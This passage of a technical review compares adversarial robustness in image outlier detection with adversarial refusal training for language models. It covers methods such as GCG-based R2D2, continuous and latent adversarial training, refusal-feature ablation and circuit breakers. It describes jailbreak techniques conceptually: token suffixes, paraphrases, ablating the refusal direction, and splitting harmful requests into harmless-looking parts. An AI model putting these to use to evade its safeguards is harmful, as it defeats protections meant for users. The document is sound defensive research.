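ATOM's AUROC of 44.7% for altered outliers is harder to explain. Chen and colleagues had measured 83.8% on CIFAR-10 with 100 search steps and five restarts. Azizmalayeri and colleagues, who got the lower figure, also used 100 steps and a budget of 8/255. The different outlier collections are a likely cause, because ATOM's results had already varied widely from one collection to another, but differences in the attack or the trained network could also have contributed. ATOM's 15.6% for altered normal images is less surprising,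 because it never trains on them.

HAT also did slightly better than ALOE against altered outliers, although it had seen no outliers in training. Chen and colleagues had found adversarial training on normal images nearly useless for a detector under attack, but the two results use different measures, budgets and detector scores. Much of HAT's apparent advantage came from the choice of score. Its figure here uses OpenMax, which recalibrates the network's class scores. With the classifier's plain confidence, HAT's AUROC on altered outliers was 54.8%, about the same as ALOE's.

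### Adding generated outliers

ATD, the adversarially trained discriminator, separates the detector from the classifier. A network already trained with HAT converts each image into a list of features, and a small second network, the discriminator, uses those features to classify the image as normal or not. A third network, the generator, produces artificial feature lists meant to pass as normal. The discriminator trains on normal images, real outliers and the generator's output. An inner search alters the normal images and real outliers but not the generated features, since the generator is already trained to fool the discriminator.

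The real outliers used in training were photographs of food, but the discriminator still had an AUROC of 86.2% on attacked outliers from the eight test collections, none of which showed food. This is good evidence that resistance to a known attack can carry over to new sources of outliers. Without an attack, the discriminator detected outliers better than ALOE or HAT but worse than the vision transformer.

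The result depended on the HAT network's features. When Azizmalayeri and colleagues replaced that network with one trained in the ordinary way, AUROC with both sides attacked fell from 69.3% to 2.9%. With the HAT network, it fell only to 68.8% when they used AutoAttack, a combination of four attacks, at the same budget. Generating features and training the discriminator had therefore not only exploited a weakness in one search method. But AutoAttack still changes each pixel by at most 8/255, so it doesn't test damage such as blur or fog.

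### What a guarantee covers

A failed attack shows only that one search found nothing. Searches that follow the gradient can fail on outliers because a network may respond to an outlier with zeros throughout a layer, which gives the search no direction to follow. In *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data*, Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein (2020) found that attacks copied from other networks showed some detectors to be much less robust than they had seemed. They proposed a training method, GOOD (guaranteed out-of-distribution detection), that guarantees an upper limit on the classifier's confidence near an outlier.

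The method calculates with ranges instead of single values. For example, suppose a unit computes 2a − b from two pixels with values of 0.5 and 0.2, and the attacker can change each by up to 0.1. Then a lies between 0.4 and 0.6, b lies between 0.1 and 0.3, and the output must lie between 0.5 and 1.1. Each layer calculates its ranges from those of the previous layer, and the last layer gives an upper limit on the confidence that no change within the budget can exceed. GOOD trains the network to keep this limit low for its training outliers.

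The limit is always valid but may be much too high, because the calculation treats every unit as if it could reach its extreme independently of the others, and the error grows with each layer. The true worst case lies between the highest confidence that an attack finds and the calculated limit. Bitterwolf and colleagues report an AUROC for each of these two bounds. The guaranteed AUROC compares the upper limit for each outlier with the confidence on unaltered normal images.

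The method worked very well for house numbers. When each pixel could change by up to 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, guaranteed AUROC was 97.3% on CIFAR-100 images and 98.9% on photographs of classrooms, though training had used other outliers. A digit classifier was less successful with handwritten letters, which were absent from its training data. Its AUROC was 99.0% on unaltered letters but 53.8% under an attack that could change each pixel by up to 0.3, and the guaranteed figure was only 3.3%. Perfect separation is impossible because even people cannot tell some letters, such as i and l, from digits.

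The ceiling holds for any image it is computed for, including one from a new source, but whether it is low enough to be useful has to be tested, as the letters show. If the network is already confident about an unaltered outlier, the ceiling near that outlier is at least as high and gives no protection. The ceiling also covers only changes within the chosen limit per pixel. Some pixels in the blurred mailbox changed by 0.4, which is more than any limit used in these experiments. Bitterwolf and colleagues found that guarantees often remained useful at somewhat larger limits than those used in training, but those guarantees still covered only the same kind of change.

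On CIFAR-10, training for the guarantee at first made the classifier worse at detecting unaltered outliers. With the ceiling applied to every training outlier, AUROC on unaltered CIFAR-100 images was 70.0%, compared with 84.3% for an ordinary classifier. Some of the training outliers were web images that showed the normal classes, and lowering the ceiling for them also lowered confidence on normal images. Bitterwolf and colleagues then lowered the ceiling only for the 80% of outliers in each batch where it was already lowest, for much the same reason that ATOM skips the outliers closest to the normal data. AUROC rose to 85.6%, with a guaranteed AUROC of 42.3% at a budget of 0.01.

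ACET, trained on the same web images, kept an AUROC of 74.5% under attack in this test, well above the partly guaranteed network's 48.2%. ACET's guaranteed AUROC was zero, but the calculated limits were too loose to show whether an attack could break it completely. A developer therefore had to choose between higher measured resistance and lower resistance that was guaranteed.

GOOD also needed fairly shallow networks to keep its limits tight, and its CIFAR-10 classifiers reached an accuracy of only about 90%. The same three researchers addressed this in Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021), in *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*. They also broke two published defences there with better-adapted attacks. Their new method, ProoD, assigns the guarantee to a small separate discriminator, so that the classifier itself can have any design. The discriminator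 estimates the probability s that an image x is normal, and the system combines the two as

$$p_k(x) \;=\; s(x)\,q_k(x) \;+\; \frac{1-s(x)}{K}$$

where q_k is the classifier's probability for class k and K is the number of classes. If the discriminator is sure that an image is an outlier, s is zero and every class gets the same probability. Because q_k can never exceed 1, the final confidence can never exceed

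$$\frac{1}{K} + \frac{K-1}{K}\,s_{\max}$$

where s_max is the highest value that s can reach within the budget. Suppose there are ten classes and the range calculation shows that s stays below 20% around the photograph of the mailbox. An attacker may make the classifier 100% certain of a speed limit of 70, but the system's confidence will stay below 28%.

The classifier trains with ordinary outlier exposure, so it usually recognises unaltered outliers by itself. The discriminator matters most when an attack has fooled the classifier. A cautious discriminator also lowers confidence on normal images. Meinke and colleagues can shift it towards higher values of s, but this also raises the ceiling on confidence for attacked outliers. Hein and colleagues had proved that ordinary networks become increasingly confident far from their training data, and a further constraint on the discriminator's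 last layer prevents this.

Azizmalayeri and colleagues thought guaranteed methods of this kind could not compete with adversarially trained ones at a budget of 8/255. GOOD's CIFAR-10 budget was 0.01, about a third of that. Meinke and colleagues deliberately excluded altered normal images from ProoD's guarantee. Training on such images tends to reduce accuracy, and some small alterations arguably do make a normal image unusual enough to reject. ProoD's guarantee therefore does not cover an attacker who changes a real stop sign until the system ignores it.

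## How are language models trained to refuse prompts found by attack?

Developers usually start with a language model that already refuses plainly worded harmful requests, and then attack it. Suppose the model refuses to help a user break into a neighbour's email account, but an attack finds a rewording that gets it to give instructions. The developers pair the reworded prompt with a refusal and fine-tune the model on the pair, which means continuing its training on a small set of new examples. They mix in ordinary conversations so that the model stays useful. The fine-tuned model has different weaknesses, so they repeat the process.

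Refusal is not always the correct response. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, describes adversarial fine-tuning that trains Gemini models to ignore instructions an attacker has hidden in material they read, such as an email, and to finish the user's task. Google DeepMind also combined this training with other defences and evaluated Gemini 2.5 with adaptive attacks, which are adjusted to the defence. Methods for teaching refusal are better documented for open models with 2 to 32 billion parameters, which outside researchers can download and retrain.

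In the simplest version of the loop, developers run the attack before training and then train the model on a fixed list of the prompts it found. The list becomes outdated as the model changes, as the old fooling images did for the digit classifier. In adversarial training, developers instead run the attack during training, against the model's current weights.

The attacker picks a harmful answer, often just its compliant opening, and searches for changes to the prompt that make this answer more probable. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives every possible next token a probability. The probability of the whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

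### Searching over tokens

*HarmBench* (2024), a framework for testing attacks and refusals, introduced a training method called R2D2, or robust refusal dynamic defence. Its attack is greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), which adds a string of tokens to the request and keeps swapping tokens in ways that make the target answer more probable. One full search takes about 20 minutes on a data-centre GPU for a model with 7 billion parameters. R2D2 saves time by keeping a pool of 180 attack prompts and continuing each search where it left off:

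1. Draw eight prompts from the pool at random.
2. Improve each of them with five GCG steps against the current model.
3. Update the model on these eight prompts and on some ordinary conversations.
4. After every 50 updates, restart a fifth of the pool from scratch, so that the prompts stay varied.

Training took 500 updates, so each place in the pool was drawn about 22 times. A full search for every prompt drawn would have taken about 1,300 GPU-hours, while R2D2 took 128 (16 hours on eight GPUs).

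The loss for each attack prompt has two parts. If p_h is the probability of the target harmful answer and p_r the probability of a fixed refusal, they are

$$-\ln(1-p_h)\;-\;\ln p_r$$

Minimizing the first term makes the harmful answer less likely, and minimizing the second makes the refusal more likely. If an attack has brought p_h to 0.2 and p_r to 0.01, the loss is 0.22 + 4.61, or about 4.8. If training then brings p_h to 0.001 and p_r to 0.9, the loss falls to about 0.1, close to its minimum of zero.

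A third part is the usual training loss on ordinary conversations. Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024) point out in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* that a model trained without it can minimise the other two parts by giving the same refusal to every prompt. They also found that the R2D2 model, which was trained with it, refused to tell a story when the request had the same grammatical form as the harmful requests in training.

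### Searching over embeddings

GCG is slow because text is discrete. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10^90 possible strings of 20 tokens. The gradient shows which small change would help the attacker, but that change may not lead to an actual token, so GCG uses the gradient only to shortlist token swaps and then has to try them. Xhonneux and colleagues count 2,565 forward passes, in which the model computes an output, and five backward passes, in which it computes a gradient, for the five GCG steps in R2D2.

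A language model first converts each token into an embedding, a long list of numbers. Xhonneux and colleagues' method, continuous adversarial training (CAT), changes those numbers directly. Any small change is allowed, so the search can follow the gradient, as it does with pixels, without testing candidates. CAT takes ten steps, each with one forward and one backward pass, so it needs 20 passes for each altered prompt, compared with 2,570 for R2D2.

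The perturbation set contains every change that moves each token's embedding by no more than a fixed distance. Xhonneux and colleagues set this distance at between 5% and 10% of the average length of an embedding, depending on the model. Suppose embeddings had only two numbers, with "email" at (0.90, 0.20) and "letter" at (0.30, 0.80). The search might move "email" to (0.87, 0.26), which is within the limit but is not the embedding of any token, so nobody can type it. At distances this small, the set around a token probably contains no other token's embedding, so the search may never reach a real prompt other than the original.

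CAT therefore trains models on inputs that no ordinary user could enter. Xhonneux and colleagues hoped that resistance to these inputs would carry over to real text, and found that it often did for the attacks they tried. The search was necessary for this, as one model became no more robust when they fine-tuned it in a similar way without altering the embeddings.

Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, use a slightly modified version of CAT, which minimises

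$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\;\max_{\delta\in\Omega}\big[\ln p(y_h\mid x+\delta)-\ln p(y_r\mid x+\delta)\big]\;+\;\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim U}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\text{old}}(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,p(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

Here x + δ is the harmful request with altered embeddings, y_h is the harmful answer and y_r is the refusal. The attacker changes δ to raise the difference in the square brackets, and the trainer changes the model's weights to lower it. Suppose the attacker finds a δ that gives the harmful answer a probability of 0.2 and the refusal 0.01. The difference is ln 0.2 − ln 0.01, or about 3.0. If training then changes these probabilities to 0.001 and 0.9 for the same δ, the difference falls to about −6.8.

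The last term keeps the model close to its old behaviour on a set U of ordinary prompts. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new model's probabilities have moved from the old ones. Suppose a user asks for a bedtime story, and the old model has a 99% probability of starting the story and a 1% probability of refusing. If the new model has the same probabilities, the divergence is zero. If it is now equally likely to refuse or to start the story, the divergence is 0.64, and training moves the model back toward the old probabilities.

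Unlike R2D2's loss, the difference in the square brackets has no minimum. Raising the refusal's probability from 0.9 to 1 lowers the loss by only 0.1. Cutting the harmful answer's probability from 0.001 to 0.00001 lowers it by 4.6, although that change hardly matters to a user. Xhonneux and colleagues added cut-offs so that training would not push either part too far. They also tried R2D2's version of the first part, which has a minimum, but could not find settings that made a model both robust and useful. Hu and colleagues removed the cut-offs because they found this improved robustness.

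The original CAT also differs in that its attacker raises the probability of the harmful answer but ignores that of the refusal. For ordinary prompts, the original trains the model on answers from a collection of conversations instead of comparing it with an earlier version of itself. Xhonneux and colleagues acknowledge that this may change how the model behaves on unrelated tasks. Hu and colleagues also dropped the distance limit, so only the number of search steps constrains the attacker. The perturbation set then has no fixed size, and the perturbations the model trains against depend on how far the search gets.

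A variant called CAPO needs no ordinary conversations. It measures how much more the trained model favours the refusal over the harmful answer than the original model did on the unaltered request. If h is this gain, in logarithms, the loss is

$$\Big(h-\frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2$$

With β at 0.25, the target for h is 2, so the probability of the refusal relative to the harmful answer should rise about sevenfold. Overshooting the target also raises the loss, so training does not push the model towards refusal past that point.

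### Starting the search from a paraphrase

Small changes to the embeddings of a plainly worded request may never come near a long and cleverly worded version of it. The method described in *MixAT* (2025) therefore rewords the request first and then searches around the embeddings of the new wording. Its perturbation set is

$$\{\,x'+\delta \;:\; x'\in R(x),\;\|\delta\|\le\epsilon\,\}$$

where R(x) is a set of paraphrases of the request x and ε is the distance limit. The paraphrases come from an existing attack that applies predefined strategies for rewording a request. This attack is cheap, so most of the computation can go into the search over embeddings. For each batch, MixAT starts from paraphrases with probability α and from the plain requests otherwise.

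DualAT, a simpler combination, alternates between training on paraphrases and training on the plain request with altered embeddings. It never alters the embeddings of a paraphrase. ATOM's house-number detector resisted two attacks used separately but failed when they were combined.

When the training prompts were compared for similarity, those with both kinds of change were the furthest from the original request and closer to the prompts that GCG finds, although GCG was not used to make them. This is a reason to expect some resistance to attacks outside the training set, but a model may not treat similar prompts alike. A version of MixAT that also trained on GCG prompts was only slightly more robust and cost eight times as much to train.

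### Searching over hidden activations

Latent adversarial training (LAT) searches for attacks by changing a language model's hidden activations. The model processes its embeddings in a few dozen layers, each of which adds to a list of numbers kept for each token, called the residual stream. The hidden activations are the intermediate values of this list. Later layers tend to represent more abstract features than individual words, so one change there might have the same effect as many different wordings of a prompt.

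Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, had another reason for attacking the hidden layers. Earlier research had suggested that fine-tuning often suppresses a harmful ability without removing it, so they hoped that training against attacks on the hidden activations would reach the parts of the network responsible for the ability. They call this a hypothesis. A lower attack success rate alone would not confirm it, because better suppression would also lower the rate.

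The attack used by Sheshadri and colleagues changes activations at four evenly spaced layers at once, with a separate budget for each layer. It alters only the prompt's activations, because the attacker's loss uses the harmful answer and the trainer's loss uses the refusal, so a change made at the positions of one answer would not fit the other. In their main jailbreak experiments, they also attacked the embeddings.

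Earlier work on LAT used an untargeted attack, which only makes the correct answer less likely. Sheshadri and colleagues instead use an attack that aims for a particular harmful answer, as CAT does. In their comparison, untargeted training did about as well as targeted training against some attacks and much worse against others. Most wrong answers, such as nonsense, are harmless, and much of an untargeted search may go toward finding those.

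Sheshadri and colleagues also needed harmful answers to use as targets. They had a language model write many harmful requests, grouped these by meaning, and kept one from each group for variety. One model, trained to be helpful, wrote the harmful answers, and a second, instructed to refuse, wrote the refusals. To preserve ordinary behaviour, they tried both training on ordinary conversations and penalising divergence from the original model. The penalty generally worked better, and Hu and colleagues later adopted it for CAT.

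Hidden activations are even further removed from text than embeddings. A search over them may reach a state that no prompt produces, so LAT, like CAT, has to be tested with real prompts.

### Removing the feature that drives refusal

Searching for the most damaging change may be unnecessary if it is already known. In *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training* (2024), Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues built on earlier evidence that refusal depends largely on one direction in a model's hidden activations. They find this direction, which they call the refusal feature, by subtracting the average activations over harmless requests from the average over harmful ones.

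Removing the feature from an activation h means subtracting the part of h that lies along it:

$$h' = h-(\hat r\cdot h)\,\hat r$$

where r̂ is the feature scaled to length 1. Suppose r̂ is (0.6, 0.8) and h is (2, 1). The part along r̂ has length 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2, so h' is (2, 1) − (1.2, 1.6) = (0.8, −0.6). Nothing of h' now lies along r̂, and whatever the model had encoded in the other direction is still there.

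Yu and colleagues found that four kinds of jailbreak each moved the activations of three models, on average, away from the refusal feature and towards those of harmless requests. They then reran the successful jailbreaks with the feature reset to its usual value for harmful requests, and the attacks mostly stopped working. The second result is stronger evidence because it shows that the attacks depended on the change in the feature.

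Their training method, ReFAT, removes the feature from some of the harmful requests in each batch and trains the model to refuse them anyway, so the model has to recognise harm by other signs. Because training changes the feature, ReFAT recomputes it every four steps from 32 harmful and 32 harmless requests. Half of the training data is ordinary conversations, with 150 further requests that sound dangerous but are not. After training, the model runs without the feature being removed.

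The reduction in computation is large. The table gives Yu and colleagues' counts of passes per training example, including the pass that updates the model. Plain refusal training uses harmful requests that no attack has altered.

| Method | What the attack changes | Forward passes | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Nothing | 1 | 1 |
| R2D2 | Tokens | 2,566 | 6 |
| CAT | Embeddings | 11 | 11 |
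| LAT | Hidden activations | 11 | 11 |
| ReFAT | The refusal feature | 1.5 | 1 |

Counts of passes exaggerate the difference in running time, because a GPU can test many of GCG's candidate swaps in parallel. R2D2 used over 700 times as many passes as Sheshadri and colleagues' combined training, but only about 36 times as many GPU-hours.

ReFAT relies on removal of the refusal feature being close to the worst change an attacker could make. To check this, Yu and colleagues compared adding the refusal feature's direction with adding each of 99 random directions, and found that the feature from the last few layers was close to the most damaging. But random directions are a weak comparison in a space with thousands of dimensions, and a search like LAT's would have been a harder test.

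If refusal depends on one feature, a model trained to do without it may simply come to depend on another. Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, try to prevent this by repeating the removal. They borrow the term from safety engineering, where a system that fails closed denies access when part of it breaks. Their method goes through ten rounds:

1. Search for a direction in the activations that controls refusal in the current model.
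2. Add it to the directions found in earlier rounds.
3. Remove all of them from the activations for harmful requests, at every layer and token.
4. Train the model to refuse despite the removal, while keeping its behaviour on harmless requests close to that of the original model.

Coalson and Hong trained one model for ten rounds, removing every direction found so far in each round. When they then removed all ten directions at once, the model answered only 1% of harmful requests. A model trained with only the newest direction removed in each round answered 97% in the same test. This second model had several directions that could trigger refusal, but they did not work as independent backups.

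The effect of the later rounds is less clear. Only the first five directions were noticeably active when the model read harmful requests. Coalson and Hong suggest that later rounds may produce kinds of refusal that do not lie along a single direction, which their method could not detect.

Coalson and Hong also varied the weight given to ordinary data when training a small model. With no weight on that data, the model answered only 40.8% of harmless requests. With a weight of 2, it answered 94.5%, and the average success rate of four attacks rose only from 0.1% to 1.8%. Before training, they had each model write its own refusals and ordinary answers. Answers written by another model gave worse results, perhaps because the trained model also picked up the other model's style.

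### Redirecting harmful states

All these methods start from a harmful request and alter either its words or the model's internal activations, whereas Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, start from the harmful answer. They reason that a model has to pass through certain internal states to write such an answer, whatever the prompt, so if training makes those states unusable, developers do not have to find the prompts that lead to them.

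Zou and colleagues' method, representation rerouting, uses two sets of text. One contains harmful answers, and the other contains text the model should still handle normally, such as ordinary conversations and harmless requests that sound dangerous. If the model already refuses well, they often delete the request and keep only the harmful answer. This keeps the model's refusal from interfering, so training reaches the states that occur once refusal has failed. They also add refusals to the second set so that the model keeps refusing.

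A frozen copy of the original model reads the same text as the model in training. On harmful text, the loss is

$$\max\big(0,\;\cos(h_{\text{old}},h_{\text{new}})\big)$$

where h_old and h_new are the two models' activations and the cosine measures how closely their directions agree. If h_old is (3, 4) and h_new is (4, 3), the cosine is 0.96 and training pushes h_new away. If h_new becomes (4, −3), it is at right angles to h_old, the loss is zero and the push stops. The maximum is there because turning the activations any further would bring no benefit. On the second set, the loss is simply the distance between h_old and h_new, so the model tries to keep those activations unchanged.

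At the start of training, all the weight is on the loss for the harmful text, and by the end the two losses count equally. The model does not learn any particular refusal from the harmful text, so once redirected it may write incoherently instead of declining politely.

Training with circuit breakers therefore uses no attack-found prompts and no inner search. The training text still has to cover a range, but of harmful answers instead of attacks. Zou and colleagues say that results generally improve when this text matches the kinds of harm a developer wants to prevent. Attacks still influenced the finished models somewhat, because Zou and colleagues chose the method's settings using attack prompts from HarmBench's validation set, much as damaged images had influenced ATOM's settings.

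## How closely does refusing a harmful prompt resemble rejecting an outlier image?

Bai, Jones and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic applied outlier exposure directly to harmful prompts in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). They had collected two sets of conversations between paid workers and language models. In one set, the workers asked for ordinary help, such as editing a document. In the other, they tried to provoke harmful answers, for instance by asking for help planning a bank robbery. The researchers used the conversations mainly to train an assistant, but in a side experiment they treated the ordinary prompts as in-distribution and the harmful ones as outliers.

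Their detector works on a language model's hidden activations as it reads a prompt. From the helpfulness prompts it computes the average activations μ and the covariance matrix Σ, which records how much each number varies and how the numbers vary together. It then scores the activations x of a new prompt:

$$\text{score}(x) = (x-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)\;-\;(x-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma_{\text{diag}}^{-1}(x-\mu)$$

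The first term is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far x is from the average relative to the usual spread of the data. The second is the same distance calculated as if the numbers in x varied independently, so the difference mostly reflects unusual combinations. Suppose x has only two numbers, each with average 0 and variance 1, and they usually rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.8. Each number is equally far from its average in a prompt at (1, 1) and a prompt at (1, −1), but the first prompt scores 1.1 − 2 = −0.9 and the second scores 10 − 2 = 8.

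Without any harmful examples, the best AUROC was about 85%, from the middle layers of a model with 52 billion parameters. Bai and colleagues then took ten harmful prompts, copied them until they matched the number of helpfulness prompts, and trained a linear classifier to separate the two groups by their activations, leaving the language model unchanged. AUROC rose to 94%, give or take two points. With ten harmful examples, a model with 13 million parameters reached 86%, about the same as the model 4,000 times larger had reached without any.

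The experiment shows that a few examples can greatly improve detection of harmful prompts from the same collection. It doesn't test harmful prompts from a new source or prompts adapted to evade the detector. The workers wrote their prompts to get harmful answers from an assistant, not to make the prompts' activations resemble those of a helpful request.

One of the co-authors had already attacked this kind of detector on images in *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection* (Fort, 2022). Fort used CIFAR-100 as the normal data and 128 CIFAR-10 images as outliers. He changed each pixel of the outliers by at most 1/255 to make each detector score them as normal. The table gives AUROC before and after the attack.

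| Detector's score | Unaltered outliers | Attacked outliers |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier's confidence | 94.28% | 27.48% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 97.98% | 41.33% |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance | 97.11% | 71.84% |
| Match with class names (CLIP) | 94.68% | below 10% |

The relative distance, which inspired Bai and colleagues' score, lost the least under attack, but that was still 25 points. Their detector might lose less because text is harder to attack than pixels. Its 94% on unaltered prompts doesn't show how well it would withstand an attack, since all four image detectors did about as well before they were attacked.

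### Harm and unfamiliarity

In *Trust The Typical*, Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026) argue that harmful prompts can be treated as outliers. They think safe requests occupy a fairly compact region of a model's representations, and that adversarial prompts must fall outside it because they work by departing from natural language. Their detector, T3, adapts a method for images. It learns from about 40,000 safe prompts and no harmful ones, and flags any text whose position relative to its nearest neighbours is unusual.

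On two hate-speech collections, at a threshold that caught 95% of the harmful texts, T3 wrongly flagged 2.0% and 3.5% of safe prompts, while the best competing methods flagged 75.2% and 61.7%. But the harmful texts were tweets and the safe ones were instructions for an assistant, so a detector could score well by distinguishing tweets from instructions. OR-Bench, a set of harmless requests that sound harmful, provides better evidence. On it, Ganguly and colleagues report 75% fewer over-refusals than with traditional methods.

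*Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* (2025) tests for this problem in models that read both images and text. Two simple detectors trained on 414 harmless examples outperformed published jailbreak detectors when the harmless test examples came from the same collection as the training examples. Their performance fell significantly when the test included harmless inputs from other sources, apparently because they had learned the features of that collection. The paper's proposed remedy includes outlier exposure.

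A harmful request can also be familiar to the model. Karunanayake and colleagues distinguish a semantic shift, where something of a new class appears, from a covariate shift, where a known thing looks different. For a model trained on much of the web, a plain question about getting into a neighbour's email may be neither. Hu and colleagues similarly describe harmful requests in the past tense or in another language as natural inputs just outside the data used for adversarial training, although the model may have been trained on plenty of similar text before that.

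A traffic-sign classifier accepts a few classes and can reject nearly everything else, but an assistant should answer nearly everything and refuse only a small, scattered set of requests. The classifier can therefore reject unfamiliar images with little harm, while an assistant that refused unfamiliar requests would turn away many harmless ones. For this reason, training on known attacks is less likely to protect a language model than a classifier against unforeseen ones.

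Detectors can avoid part of the problem by using prompts labelled as harmful. The detector in *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures* (Qiu and Li, 2026) compares a prompt's distance from a typical harmful prompt with its distance from a typical harmless one. An odd but harmless request may be far from both but no closer to the harmful one. The detector beat Llama Guard 3, a released safety filter, by 17 to 31 AUROC points on four test sets, but only after Qiu and Li had adapted it to each set.

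### The refusal and the "none of these" label

A refusal resembles the extra class in ATOM more than the uniform target in outlier exposure. A uniform output indicates that the classifier has no basis for choosing a class, which is closer to abstention, whereas a model that refuses a harmful request may be able to answer it. Circuit breakers are closer to the uniform target, since they disrupt the harmful answer without training the model to give any particular reply.

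When the defence fails, a fooled classifier can only produce a mistake, because no traffic-sign label is correct for a mailbox. A language model that fails to refuse may give a correct and useful answer to the harmful prompt. If refusal training suppresses an ability without removing it, an attacker can still use that ability by disguising the prompt in any way that avoids the suppression. This is a reason to expect refusal training to protect less well against unforeseen attacks than outlier training does in classifiers.

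A language model's written answer can be checked before the user sees it, whereas an image classifier outputs only a label, which contains little that would reveal an attack. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, regard this as a new opportunity for defence and point to strong results from separate classifiers that read a model's inputs and outputs. In image research, early detectors looked for traces of small pixel changes and mostly failed. A classifier that reads the answer may recognise harmful instructions even if the prompt hid the request in an unfamiliar way, so it could protect the whole system where refusal training alone would not.

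### Pixel budgets and embedding budgets

The pixel budget in image research is a rough stand-in for "looks the same to a person". Wording has no comparable measure. In a question about how to get into "my neighbour's" email account, changing those words to "my own" is a very small edit, but it makes the request harmless. Translating the original question into French changes almost every word and leaves it just as harmful.

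A limit on embedding distance doesn't do for prompts what a pixel budget does for images. A pixel budget limits how an attacker may change a picture, whereas an embedding budget mainly controls the search during training, which can reach inputs that nobody could type. Hu and colleagues dropped their embedding limit simply to have fewer settings to tune. By contrast, removing the pixel budget would let the search turn a picture of a mailbox into a picture of a traffic sign, and training would then teach the detector to reject real signs.

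Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, consider the lack of a meaningful bound on attacks one of the main obstacles to progress on jailbreaks. Attackers can use role-play, social engineering, very long inputs or strings of apparent gibberish, and in some studies they can also fine-tune the model. Rando and colleagues accept that resisting small pixel changes was never enough for real security, but it was a necessary condition that researchers could state exactly and use to compare defences. They see no equivalent for jailbreaks.

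Image classifiers also fail against changes that a pixel budget doesn't cover. Schwinn and colleagues mention simple colour changes, weather conditions and adversarial patches, and compare them with rewording a harmful request politely or in the past tense. People, not automatic attacks, discovered those weaknesses in language models. The comparison supports using image classifiers as a precedent. The problem is probably worse for language, because without a distance measure developers cannot extend a known budget until it covers the rewordings they care about. Continuous adversarial training carries over to some real prompts, so a perturbation set can help without matching what attackers do. However, the size of the set doesn't indicate how far that help extends.

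### A safe output instead of an unchanged label

For images, the original input determines the correct decision, so a detector should still reject a slightly altered mailbox. Hu and colleagues contrast this with the usual goal for language models, which is to avoid harmful output whatever the prompt. They treat the prompt as a trigger, and its meaning need not stay the same when an attacker changes it. If h(y) is 1 for a harmful answer y and 0 for any other, the two goals are

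$$\begin{aligned}\text{image detector:}&\quad G(x+\delta)\ \text{rejects for every}\ \delta\in\Omega\\ \text{language model:}&\quad h(y)=0\ \text{for every prompt and every answer } y \text{ to it}\end{aligned}$$

where x is an outlier, as before. Unlimited freedom guarantees an attacker success against the image detector but not against a language model, because no prompt will work if the model never produces the harmful answer.

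Rando and colleagues consider an argument against their own position. An image classifier has to recognise guacamole but never label a cat that way, while a language model could simply never give instructions for building explosives. They reply that the same knowledge can take many forms, and that an attacker can split a harmful request into questions that each look harmless. A model's answers could each be safe by its own standards and still provide the harmful information when combined.

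The argument is also limited because the output alone doesn't always determine whether an answer is harmful. Instructions for regaining access to an email account may be identical for its owner and for a thief. The argument works best for information that a model should give to nobody. In those cases, training that targets the answer, as with circuit breakers, has a better chance of stopping a prompt disguised in an unforeseen way, because the model doesn't need to recognise the prompt. The training still has to cover the different forms a harmful answer can take.

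Rando and colleagues are also sceptical of methods that look for harmful directions in a model's activations. They compare these methods with detectors that seemed to recognise adversarial images in a similar way until later attacks defeated them. They cite early evidence that methods based on a language model's activations do not reliably prevent harmful behaviour.

### Collected outliers and collected harmful prompts

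Almost any web photograph can serve as an outlier for an image classifier, but collecting harmful prompts requires someone to decide what counts as harm. Schwinn and colleagues give copyright as an example. Some robustness tests count reproducing copyrighted text as a failure, even for models whose developers never trained them to refuse it. These tests therefore measure differences in policy as well as resistance to attack.

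The choice of training examples matters for both outlier images and harmful prompts. Hu and colleagues had a language model write 1,000 prompt variants for each of 100 harmful behaviours, generating them to fit a given harmful answer. They then trained one model on the 16 most effective variants for each behaviour and another on the 16 least effective. At equal compliance with harmless requests, the first model resisted 78% of attacks from the same generator and the second resisted 39%. A model trained on a single effective variant per behaviour resisted 46%, more than the model trained on 16 ineffective ones.

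ATOM also trained on difficult outliers but had to skip the hardest, since some were normal images. If the judge correctly labels an answer harmful, the prompt that drew it belongs in the collection. Developers can therefore use their hardest examples with less risk of training the model to refuse normal requests. The parallel is close here, but the test used the same generator as the training, so it measures the benefit of selection only against a familiar attack.

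### What the model knew before safety training

Before a language model is trained to refuse, it has been pretrained on a great deal of text about crime, fraud and injury, whereas the CIFAR-10 classifiers trained with outlier exposure had to learn about outliers from the collected images. Pretraining may explain why ten harmful prompts helped Bai and colleagues' detector so much. Their linear classifier could only use distinctions already present in the activations, so ten examples may have been enough to identify the relevant one.

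*Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) describes HERALD, a detector that tracks how a signal of harm changes from one layer of a language model to the next. When the training and test prompts came from different datasets, its F1 score, which accounts for both missed harmful prompts and false alarms, fell by 4 to 8 points. HERALD accepted most of the harmless prompts in XSTest, which are written to sound dangerous. For those prompts, the signal did not rise steadily through the layers the way it did for harmful ones. The model's activations therefore carry information about harm beyond the presence of alarming words.

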